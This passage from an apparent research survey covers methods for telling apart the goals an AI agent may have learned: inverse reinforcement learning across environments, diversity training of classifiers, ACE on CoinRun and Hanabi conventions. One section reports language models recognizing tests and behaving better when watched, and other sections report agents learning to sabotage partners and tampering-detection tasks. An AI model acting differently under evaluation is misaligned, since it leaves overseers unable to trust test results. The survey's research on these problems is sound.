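The observer wants to shrink the set of rewards that satisfy all the inequalities collected so far. For each available environment, the greedy method calculates the smallest volume of this set that an experiment could remove, whichever remaining reward is the true one. It runs the experiment in the environment where this minimum is largest, then repeats. An environment can't remove more rewards from a smaller remaining set than from a larger one. Because of these diminishing returns, if the best possible strategy is guaranteed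 to remove a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume in about n · ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume.

Amin and Singh tested an approximate version in a 10 by 10 grid, where the observer could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The observer saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. The researchers measured the largest error in any cell's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method had reached that level after 16 mazes and kept improving, while the random methods seemed to stall. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller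 rewards, so random mazes could leave an observer unsure whether a cell worth 1 had any reward.

The result covers only goals that can be expressed as a reward over the chosen states. In these mazes, rewards are assigned to fixed cells. If a mouse's goal is to reach the cheese wherever the cheese is, a fixed reward over cells can't represent that goal, so an observer would have to include the cheese's position in the state.

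### When two environments are enough

An optimal agent reveals only inequalities, but an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly reveals exact numbers. Cao and colleagues show that two environments can then be enough. If λ is the weight of the randomness bonus, the reward in one environment with transition rules T must have the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′

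The expression for the reward depends on the policy π, which is known, and on v(s), the long-run value of each state, which is not. Observing the same agent in a second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with a second set of unknown values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, so n states and k actions give nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the two environments differ enough in the effects of actions, or in how heavily the agent discounts later rewards, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

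*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone observes the agent. For n states, the test checks that the matrix of the equations' coefficients has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of independent equations. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid also passed, although they differed only in how often the agent's moves missed their intended cell.

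The same paper proves that no number of environments is enough if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. The coin's position in the corridor is such a variable. An agent could receive an extra reward of 5 whenever the coin is in cell 1, regardless of what the agent does, and it would behave the same way. This ambiguity seems harmless for a list of goals, because it doesn't affect any of the agent's choices.

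Rolland and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that every reward compatible with the observed environments should produce optimal behavior in a given new one. A similar rank calculation checks this. In a windy grid with 400 states, four demonstrators, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to predict optimal behavior under new winds even though they didn't identify the reward, and further demonstrators added nothing. This is probably the more useful standard for comparing goals because it ignores distinctions that could never affect behavior in the environments that matter, although someone has to specify those environments.

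### Designing environments around candidate goals

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by how much the remaining uncertainty about the reward could cost. Their method keeps a probability for each candidate reward R and selects the transition rules T that solve

max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

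V*(R, T) is the best possible total reward under R, and V(π, R, T) is what policy π earns. The difference is the policy's regret. The method first finds the policy that best compromises between the candidate rewards, then looks for the environment where that policy's average regret is highest.

Suppose the candidate goals in the corridor are "get the coin" and "reach cell 5", each with probability ½ and a reward of 1, and episodes last two steps. With the coin in cell 5, one policy satisfies both goals, so the average regret is 0. With the coin in cell 1, a policy can reach only one end, so it loses 1 under one of the goals and its average regret is 0.5. The method would therefore put the coin in cell 1. It would also avoid unsolvable mazes, because all policies do equally badly there and regret is zero.

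Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a method for inferring a demonstrator's goals in a maze with three goal squares and some lava squares. The demonstrator always went to the nearest goal square, and the method could move obstacles between rounds. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the method had located all three goals and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Placing obstacles at random also did not reveal all three goals, and some of the resulting mazes had no route to a goal.

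The advantage was less consistent in larger tasks. The researchers inferred rewards for a continuous maze and three simulated robots, trained new policies on those rewards, and scored them in ten unfamiliar environments. A score of 100 means the policy performed as well as the demonstrator, and 0 means it performed as well as random behavior.

| Task | Designed environments | Random environments | One environment |
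|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments worked better than using one in every task, though only slightly in one of them. Designing the environments clearly helped in the maze and, less certainly, for the swimmer. For the other two robots, the differences were small and within the margin of error.

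### Failures that look like preferences

These methods treat what an agent does as evidence of what it is rewarded for, which is risky if the agent is incompetent. In Amin and Singh's third maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away. It might value x too little to walk that far, or it might be unable to find its way through 11 steps of unfamiliar maze. An observer who assumes the agent behaves optimally has to attribute the choice to the reward. If the agent got stuck in a corner, the same observer would have to conclude that the corner was worth staying in.

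Models that allow for mistakes solve only part of this problem, because a systematic failure can be common even when it makes the agent much worse at achieving its goal. For example, the maze agent that seemed to prefer a gem often couldn't detect the line.

A simple control is to test ability separately. If the agent can reach x in the same maze once y is removed, its earlier choice of y is better evidence of a preference. As further controls, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure how well an agent pursues the suspected wrong goal, because low reward for the intended goal could just mean that the agent is lost. They also compare the agent with others trained only on the kind of level used in the test, rather than with a perfect score, because some of those levels are impossible to solve.

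### Rewards that change with the environment

Combining experiments also requires the reward to stay the same across environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) allows part of it to vary. The person's reward in each task is the sum of a known reward for that task, such as one for parallel parking, and an unknown reward that is the same in every task. An observer who can choose the tasks can identify the unknown reward.

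Comparing policies from two environments can sometimes reveal that the assumption of a single fixed reward is wrong. In a grid with 100 states and four actions, Cao and colleagues' method produces 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If one fixed reward did not produce both policies, the equations will usually have no solution. An incorrect model of the agent's mistakes could also cause this, so the lack of a solution doesn't show which assumption was wrong.

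An agent might also seek the coin in rooms with blue walls and go right in rooms with red walls. No single reward over positions explains this, but a reward that also depends on wall color does. If the observer lets rewards depend on every detail of an environment, any pattern of behavior fits some reward, and nothing learned in one environment applies to another. To infer goals across environments, the observer has to rule out most such rewards beforehand.

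Skalse and colleagues prove how severe this problem can be when transition rules change. In the old environment, an action with two equally likely outcomes could give rewards of −9 and 11 instead of 1 each time without changing the agent's behavior. But if a new environment produces the first outcome 90 percent of the time, the original average is still 1, while the alternative becomes

0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 11 = −7

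Any other number could replace −7. The two rewards have to satisfy one equation for the average in the old environment and one for the average in the new environment, and two such equations always have a solution if the outcome probabilities differ. The theorem extends this to whole environments. For any reward R₁, any old and new transition rules, and any desired function L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that preserves the average reward of every action under the old rules and whose average under the new rules is L(s, a) wherever the transition probabilities changed. If they changed in enough states, behavior in the old environment places essentially no limits on which behavior the inferred reward makes optimal in the new one.

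This requires a reward that can depend on the state that follows an action. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed between outcomes, and the theorem no longer applies. If it depends only on the state the agent reaches, as in Amin and Singh's work, the values −9 and 11 would also apply to every other action that leads to those states, and the agent's behavior elsewhere could rule them out.

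The more encouraging result for two environments, from Cao and colleagues, similarly depends on an assumption, which is that each combination of state and action has the same reward in both. A reward for reaching the coin breaks this assumption if someone adds a wall, because stepping right from cell 4 then earns 0 instead of 1. An observer could make the assumption hold again by attaching the reward to being on the coin, but would have to know that this was needed. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. Their theorem is a good reason to run an agent in the new environment instead of predicting its behavior there from an inferred reward.

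### What the agent believes

Two agents with the same goal can behave differently in a held-out environment if they expect different results from the same actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much this matters. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model and assume that the agent makes the decision with the highest average utility under that model, where utility ranges from 0 to 1. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in training.

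In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 percent of patients have high blood pressure. All of these patients do well under treatment 1, and half do well under treatment 0. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high.

Training contains no information about how the other 60 percent would respond at that blood pressure. The system could believe that treatment 1 would work for anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. The believed advantage of treatment 1 therefore lies between

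0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

This range includes zero, so a system whose only goal is to make patients well could choose either treatment. An observer who saw two such systems choose differently might wrongly conclude that they had different goals.

The bounds are narrower when the new condition was common in training, because fewer cases are unknown. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds tighten when the agent is grounded in several environments. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the possible advantage ranges from −1 to 1, and the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

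Uncertainty about the goal widens the bounds further. Suppose the system maximizes its own measure of health, which indicates health in at least 90 percent of the cases where the intended measure does. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, the lowest possible advantage falls to −1.

Experience in the new environment would help separate beliefs from goals. If both medical systems first observed how patients respond to the second drug, any remaining difference in their choices would be better evidence of different goals. However, the developer should not reward the intended choice during this experience, because that would be training the agents instead of comparing them.

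### Tests that a model recognizes

The calculations so far assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it would in the same situation elsewhere. This assumption is doubtful for current large language models. Developers and outside evaluators have reported models that write in their reasoning that a scenario is probably a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they treated a scenario as a test than when they treated it as real.

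If some cue appears in every test and never in real use, a policy can behave as intended when the cue is present and pursue another goal when it is absent. Its distance D_H from a policy with the intended goal is then zero. A fixed coin position creates the same problem in training, and adding more tests that contain the cue does not help. A policy can behave this way without representing any plan to deceive anyone. Barzdukas and colleagues' model behaved differently depending on whether a question was labeled A or B, and a policy could respond to the artificial look of a test in the same way.

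If agents recognize some but not all tests, telling them apart takes more environments. Suppose each pair among 20 agents would disagree in 5 percent of environments, but the agents recognize 90 percent of tests and all behave alike in those. If recognition is equally likely in every test, observed disagreement falls to 0.5 percent, and the number of environments needed rises from 165 to about 1,650.

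Informative tests also tend to be unnatural. A world in which each state offers a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes would reveal preferences efficiently, but it would look nothing like ordinary use. Situations taken from real use would be harder to recognize as tests, but different goals would seldom call for different actions in them. A result is more convincing if it holds both in designed environments and in ordinary ones that happen to separate the same goals.

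### Moving the separating environments into training

A developer who finds an environment that separates the intended goal from another can also train the agent on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a method that automates this. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those levels. If an agent ignores cheese that is away from the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels.

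The ideal version minimizes the highest regret that any mixture of levels could produce. Here, an agent that sees which level it is in can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of those levels it meets in deployment. Ordinary training lacks this guarantee because it minimizes only average regret.

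The researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial methods in three grid worlds. A mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, find cheese that was usually on a dish, or collect keys and open chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10 percent in the corner and chest worlds and about 1 percent in the dish world. All the adversarial methods worked in the corner world at 1 percent. The strongest one, which edited difficult levels to make similar ones and calculated regret exactly, remained robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

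An adversary that can only replay levels fails if a separating level never appears. Letting it edit levels didn't help when the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one, but when they could, training succeeded even from a starting share of zero. So the developer's choice of permitted edits partly determines which wrong goals the method can remove, much as the choice of H determines which ones a test can detect.

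Estimating regret was also difficult. Outside simple grids, nobody knows the best possible score on a level, so the practical version uses the best score the agent has achieved there. In the chest world, agents seldom did well by chance on levels with many keys and few chests, so the regret estimate for those levels was too low. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

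This approach produces an agent with the intended goal, but it doesn't list the goals that training allows. Once levels with misplaced cheese are part of training, good behavior on them no longer provides independent evidence about the agent's goal, so the developer needs other held-out environments to look for goals that still fit. The method also requires a reliable reward on the levels where the candidate goals conflict. If nobody has decided whether the mouse should go to the cheese or to the corner when they are apart, the adversary has no correct regret to maximize.

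## Training policies to disagree in unfamiliar situations

A held-out environment can reveal a difference between two policies only if training has produced both. A search could try to produce both by rewarding candidates for doing well in training and for differing from one another on inputs outside the training set. Researchers developed this approach mainly for classifiers, which assign labels to images or text.

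### Fitting the labels and disagreeing elsewhere

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background would both label every training photograph correctly, but they would disagree about a cow in the desert. The paper's method, DivDis, trains several classifiers that fit the training labels but disagree on unlabeled photographs in which animals and backgrounds occur in other combinations. A person then labels a few of the unlabeled photographs, and the method keeps the classifier that labels the most of them correctly.

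Lee and colleagues treat two classifiers as the same if they agree on every unlabeled photograph. The choice of photographs therefore determines which differences the search can find, just as the choice of held-out environments determines which differences a test of finished policies can detect.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains one model at a time. The original model learns from the labeled data in the usual way. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, the new model then minimizes

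L + α · E[−log(p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0))]

Here L is the new model's error on the labeled data, and E is the average over the unlabeled items. The original model gives label 0 probability p₁(0) and the new model gives it p₂(0), with the same notation for label 1. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the models disagree if each one's label is sampled from its own probabilities. The penalty is near zero when both models are confident in different labels and large when both are confident in the same one.

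Lee and colleagues argue that disagreement alone is a poor sign of diversity. A classifier that always outputs the opposite of another disagrees with it everywhere, yet uses exactly the same features. DivDis aims for statistical independence instead, so that one classifier's answer gives no information about the other's. It trains several output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network, and minimizes

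Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)), with the middle sum over pairs of heads

I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled data. It is zero if the answers are independent. If each head gives both labels equally often, it is highest, at log 2 (about 0.69), when the heads always agree or always disagree. It would also be zero if one head gave every item the same label, so the last term keeps the share of each label close to a chosen value p(y).

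### A two-feature example

Suppose the training data contain only red squares, labeled 1, and blue circles, labeled 0, and the original model classifies by color. A new deterministic model can fit these labels in four ways. It can classify by color, classify by shape, assign 1 only to things that are both red and square, or assign 1 to anything that is red or square.

The table shows the penalty for each option with three sets of unlabeled items. The D-BAT figures are for two models that are always 99 percent confident, so the penalty is −log(0.99² + 0.01²) = 0.02 for a disagreement and −log(2 × 0.99 × 0.01) = 3.92 for an agreement. The DivDis figures are the mutual information between the predicted labels.

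| Unlabeled items | Method | Color | Shape | Red and square | Red or square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circles and blue squares | D-BAT | 3.92 | 0.02 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Red circles and blue squares | DivDis | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| All four combinations equally | D-BAT | 3.92 | 1.97 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| All four combinations equally | DivDis | 0.69 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Red squares and blue circles | D-BAT | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
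| Red squares and blue circles | DivDis | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the unlabeled items are all red circles and blue squares, D-BAT clearly favors shape. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result, which depends on the unlabeled data containing the features in new combinations. DivDis does badly here. Shape always gives the opposite answer to color, so its mutual information with color is as high as an exact copy's. The "red and square" model has a mutual information of 0 only because it gives every unlabeled item the label 0, which the label-share term penalizes. A head that gave each label a 50 percent probability on every unlabeled item would satisfy both terms perfectly without settling on any feature.

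With all four combinations, DivDis favors shape, and so does D-BAT among models that fit the training labels. But a model that reverses the color rule everywhere would reduce D-BAT's penalty from 1.97 to 0.02 while raising the training error from 0.01 to 4.61. If α is above about 2.4, D-BAT favors this useless model over the one that uses shape.

When the unlabeled items are again red squares and blue circles, all four options have the same penalty, and nothing in either method favors shape over another copy of color.

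### What disagreement training found

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own color during training. An ordinary model learned the colors and got 12.3 percent of randomly colored digits right, while the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2 percent. In another version, the models learned to recognize the digits 0 to 4 and had to disagree on unlabeled, randomly colored digits from 5 to 9, and the better one still got 90.1 percent. So the unlabeled data can come from outside the situation that matters, as long as they are suitable. On images that joined a digit to a car or a truck, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 58.0 percent when the unlabeled images showed other objects. Chance accuracy was 50 percent.

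Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always on land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for two independently trained models. Using the same labels to pick the better of the two independent models raised their score only to 36.0 percent, and a method that makes models differ in their input gradients did no better. In this task, chance differences between training runs did not produce a model that relied on the bird instead of the background, so retraining and testing would not have found one.

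DivDis chooses between the heads using labels for the items where they disagree most. With four labels, it beat two methods that used 128 labels for further training. On the images that joined a digit to a vehicle, one label was enough to choose the head. Lee and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image affected each head's answer. One head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so a person could have chosen between them without any new label.

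### How much depends on the unlabeled data

The mix rate is the share of unlabeled items on which two features disagree, a term from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). In the example with colored shapes, D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for points in a square, where the features are horizontal and vertical position and every classifier is a straight line. In the version of DivDis it studies, which trains one model at a time, the new model's line should be at 90 degrees to the original. The angle is 45 degrees at a mix rate of 1 and about 56 degrees at 0.75, and it reaches 90 only at 0.5.

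The images with a digit and a vehicle showed the same pattern. A method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from its best mix rate, and adjusting the weight α did not restore it. Both methods fell to chance accuracy as the mix rate approached 0 and the unlabeled images came to repeat the training correlation.

The zero-distance argument also applies here, with images in place of states. If zeros always appear with cars in the unlabeled images too, a model that classifies by digit and one that classifies by vehicle give the same answers on all of them, just as the coin-seeker and the right-goer act alike when the coin is always in cell 5. Rewarding diversity more strongly doesn't help in either case. DivDis and D-BAT avoid the problem only because someone supplies inputs in which the features don't always occur together.

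Training more models did not help either. On the bird photographs, D-BAT scored 57.1 percent with two, three, four or five models, and DivDis stayed between 48 and 52 percent. Benoit and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect little from adding models alone. For n unlabeled items with two possible labels, there are always 2n − 1 ways to label them so that any two labelings agree on at most half the items and none is more than half right. With two items whose correct labels are both 0, the three labelings are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). With a thousand images, 1,999 models could disagree this much with each other without any of them labeling more than half the images correctly.

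In practice, the methods work because networks learn some features much more readily than others, so their results depend heavily on the type of network. Replacing the best network and pretraining method with the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues also tested D-BAT with the same training data and two different sets of unlabeled images. With the first set, a simple network reached 89.2 percent accuracy and a more elaborate image network reached 56.7 percent. With the second, the simple network fell to 55.4 percent and the elaborate one rose to 77.0 percent.

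These results matter for listing goals, because the number of models that fit training but disagree elsewhere is not a count of distinct goals. Five heads, for example, may contain one useful alternative or none.

Lee and colleagues did get good coverage in a much simpler problem. They used twenty heads, each of which could only separate points on a plane with a straight line, and together the heads covered the range of lines that fit the training labels. This restriction ruled out haphazard answers from the start.

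### Disagreeing selectively

D-BAT pushes two models apart on every unlabeled item, although the features they use may agree on most of them. Daniels and colleagues designed ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, to apply pressure only where two heads already tend to disagree. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. ACE finds the items on which the first head is most likely to answer 0 and the second 1, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the reverse disagreement. For two heads, the loss on unlabeled data is

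(1/k) Σ [−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ [−log p₁(1) − log p₂(0)]

where each sum runs over the k items most likely to show that kind of disagreement. With 1,000 unlabeled items and a lower bound of 0.1, split evenly, k is 50, and the loss doesn't directly affect the heads' answers on items that neither sum selects.

In the example with all four colored shapes, the pair color and shape can reach a loss of zero with any bound up to 0.5, because only color labels red circles 1 and only shape labels blue squares 1. The pair color and "red and square" can't, because color also labels every red square 1. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair always achieves the lowest possible loss if the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true share. D-BAT has this property only at a mix rate of 1, and DivDis only when the features are independent. Other pairs may still tie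 with the correct one.

Across six datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.1 outperformed the other methods when the true mix rate was 0.1, but its accuracy declined as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it was best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly at lower rates. So a user still needs a rough idea of how often the features disagree. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data rises sharply, though they admit they used the correct answers to set the threshold for a sharp rise.

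One comparison used a version of the bird photographs in which a few training images broke the usual pattern, and measured whether one head had learned the bird and the other the background.

| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% |

Someone who only needed a bird classifier could use either ACE or DivDis. ACE did considerably better at listing the rules that fit the training data, because DivDis found only an imprecise version of the background rule.

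Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on two tests in which a language model must distinguish outcomes that are good from ones that only look good because an agent tampered with the measurements. In the trusted training data, good outcomes and good-looking measurements occur together, much like the coin and the right-hand wall. ACE beat DivDis on both tests, but an existing method for detecting evidence of tampering did best. Aligned AI, which employs two of the researchers, partly funded the study, and a patent on ACE is pending.

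### Two reward hypotheses for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues had already applied ACE to reinforcement learning in 2023, and they knew of no earlier attempt to use such methods there. The same company, Aligned AI, owns ACE, and the CoinRun paper gives few details of how the algorithm works.

The researchers first trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end. To collect unlabeled data, they then had an agent move mostly right, without reward, through 50 levels with the coin in random places. They recorded the first 50 steps of each level, for a total of at most 2,500 steps. Each data point contained the two latest screen images and the action. ACE compared this data with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.

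A person could then choose between the functions by looking at two images, each showing a situation that one function rated highly, and picking the one that showed success. This choice provides one bit of information. The researchers trained an agent on the chosen function for 100,000 steps in the new levels, without using the game's reward. They also trained a "prudent" agent to maximize the average of the two functions, with no human choice. Each agent then played 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

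| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Both reward hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Chosen reward hypothesis | 71.70% |

An agent can pick up more than half the coins by accident, so its gain over a policy that always goes right is more informative than its raw collection rate. The standard agent beat that policy by 3.63 points, and the agent with the chosen reward beat it by 16.20. The agent with the chosen reward also turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

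The prudent agent gained 9.92 points. When the agent has time to reach either the coin or the right end, but not both, the average of the two rewards gives it no reason to prefer the coin.

The result is encouraging but limited. The two goals were already well known, and the study doesn't show whether the method would find an unexpected third one. The agent with the chosen reward also missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so the misses could be explained by an inaccurate reward function, too little practice or difficult levels.

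### Listing rewards before training policies

Armstrong and colleagues searched for reward functions before training policies, which turns much of the problem into classification. In the corridor, "on the coin" and "in cell 5" always occur together in training, like red and square. The unlabeled data can separate them only if it includes arrivals at a coin in another cell or arrivals in cell 5 without a coin.

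Searching over rewards avoids some of the duplication in an archive of policies. All 70 shortest paths to a flag can earn the same reward for reaching it, so different routes don't add entries to the list of rewards. The developer can also ask people to compare outcomes, which is easier than judging long recordings of behavior. The developer needs to train policies only for the rewards that seem worth pursuing.

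However, a search that maximized disagreement could fill its list with shaped versions of a single reward. For example, potential shaping that is nonzero only when the agent is in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 1 changes no training reward but makes the new function disagree with the original on unlabeled steps. The developer would have to merge such duplicates, or train a policy on each and compare the policies' behavior.

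The list also contains goals that fit the reward data, but agents may learn different goals. The standard CoinRun agent received the correct reward throughout training and still learned to go right. Similarly, a policy trained on the coin reward in new levels could learn to pursue anything yellow if the coin was always the only yellow object. Each round of this method can settle only the distinctions present in its unlabeled levels.

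### When disagreement produces bad behavior

A search could also make policies disagree directly, rather than through reward functions, but the easiest way to disagree may be to behave badly. In the corridor, the right-goer disagrees with the coin-seeker on 10 of the 16 inputs that training leaves out. A policy that walks away from the coin whenever the coin isn't in cell 5 disagrees on all 16, so a search for maximum disagreement would choose it over the right-goer.

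Requiring a policy's actions to be independent of the coin-seeker's doesn't solve the problem. The right-goer's actions have zero mutual information with the coin-seeker's, because the right-goer always does the same thing. But 5,041 other policies that behave perfectly in training also have zero mutual information with the coin-seeker over the 16 inputs, and almost all of them behave haphazardly on those inputs.

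The coin-avoider follows a simple rule of acting normally in familiar situations and doing the opposite elsewhere. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a classifier may use the difference between the unlabeled data and the training data to disagree, if it can detect that difference more easily than it can learn another feature. Daniels and colleagues likewise list disagreement based on unrelated features as a basic limitation of ACE.

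Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, wanted to train agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi whose conventions differed from those of an existing agent. In the game, two players build stacks of cards for a score of up to 25. Each sees only the other's cards and relies on hints about their own. The team scores 0 if it loses all three lives by playing wrong cards. As a baseline, the researchers trained an agent that played with a copy of itself in three quarters of games. In the rest, it played with the existing agent, and they reversed the reward.

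The baseline's new agents achieved the intended scores, almost 24 with copies of themselves and almost 0 with the agents they had trained against. But Cui and colleagues also counted how often the agents played cards that earlier hints had shown to be unplayable. This happened between 1.14 and 2.36 times per game, compared with about 0.06 times for a normal agent playing with a copy of itself. Even with partners the agents had never met, it happened 1.57 times per game. The agents had learned to recognize a partner that was not a copy and then lose the game, which does not require a new convention.

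The remedy, called ADVERSITY, makes the partner impossible to recognize from the moves so far. At each turn, it randomly treats the partner as either a copy or the existing agent. If it picks the existing agent, it draws new hidden cards consistent with that agent having made all the earlier moves, and reverses the reward for the next two moves. The chance of picking the existing agent starts at 25 percent and falls to zero over several stages of training.

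Agents trained this way still scored about 24 with their own copies and played known unplayable cards at most 0.10 times per game. Their scores with the agents they had trained against ranged from 1.9 to 9.1. One existing agent relied mostly on hints about a card's number, and the new agents trained against it consistently used color hints to mark playable cards instead. Three of these new agents, trained independently, averaged 24.09 when they played with one another, so they had found the same alternative. The corresponding baseline agents averaged 0.64. Agreement between independent runs helps show whether a search has found a real alternative or an arbitrary one. ADVERSITY agents agreed less when trained against two of the other existing agents, averaging 10.9 and 8.3 with one another.

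ADVERSITY needs a lot of computation and a game in which players take turns and see each other's actions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) adds that it may not work in games where some observations can occur only with an unfamiliar partner, because no reinterpretation can hide who the partner is. That paper's proposed remedy, CoMeDi, also failed in later tests reported in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025). In a cooking game, two CoMeDi agents scored 220 with their own copies but 2 with each other, because they blocked their partner by standing in front of the plate dispenser.

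Lauffer and colleagues require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

π ∈ BR(π′) for some partner policy π′

A cook who blocks the dispenser is not the best teammate for anyone, so the rule excludes that policy. To enforce the rule, the researchers train each agent only to maximize its own reward with a special partner. This partner learns to steer the agent toward a policy that does poorly with the other agents, and is discarded after training. In the same kitchen, the resulting agents scored 240 both with copies of themselves and with each other. The kitchen apparently had almost no incompatible strategies to find, and the earlier methods had produced sabotage instead. In another game, where teammates earn reward for collecting coins of the same color, the constrained search found two conventions, one for each color. When agents with different conventions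 played together, they first collected different colors, then adapted and earned part of the reward.

A similar rule for goals would admit a policy only if it maximizes some reward function from an approved set. The set has to be limited, because even the coin-avoider maximizes a reward for touching coins in cell 5 and keeping away from them elsewhere. If the set contains only rewards for reaching one kind of object or one place, the rule excludes the coin-avoider and keeps the right-goer. But someone has to choose the set before the search begins, and the search can't return a goal that they left out.

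## Intervening on an agent's surroundings to test what it pursues

A developer who wants to know which goal a trained agent learned can experiment on it directly, without building a new environment. A counterfactual probe changes one feature of a situation to see whether the agent's action changes. For example, the developer could move the coin after the agent's first step, push the agent back a cell, or alter a cue the agent might be following. Everything else stays the same, so any change in behavior beyond chance must come from that one feature. Watching the agent without intervening can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together.

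### Watching and intervening

A causal model lists the variables in a situation and gives each one a rule for how its value depends on the others and on chance. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in episodes where X happens to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x.

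*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) uses such models to study agents in small grid worlds. The simulator can rewind an episode, change one detail and run the rest again. One maze is shaped like a T, with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The researchers trained one agent in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the pill's side, and a second agent in mazes with every combination of floor and pill position. They then moved the pill or changed the floor at random and estimated each agent's choices from 1,000 runs.

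| Situation | First agent goes left | Second agent goes left |
|---|---|---|
| The pill happens to be on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| The researchers put the pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| The researchers lay the floor that went with a pill on the left | 99.6% | 51.5% |

The first agent followed the floor and mostly ignored the pill. The second agent had the same type of network and found the pill on either floor, so the pill's position was there to use. The fall from 99.6 to 53.6 percent comes from how often each floor f occurs:

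P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) · P(f | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) · P(f)

In undisturbed mazes, whenever the pill is on the left, the floor is the one the first agent associates with left. After the intervention, both floors are equally likely, so the agent goes left only about half the time.

### Finding the leader

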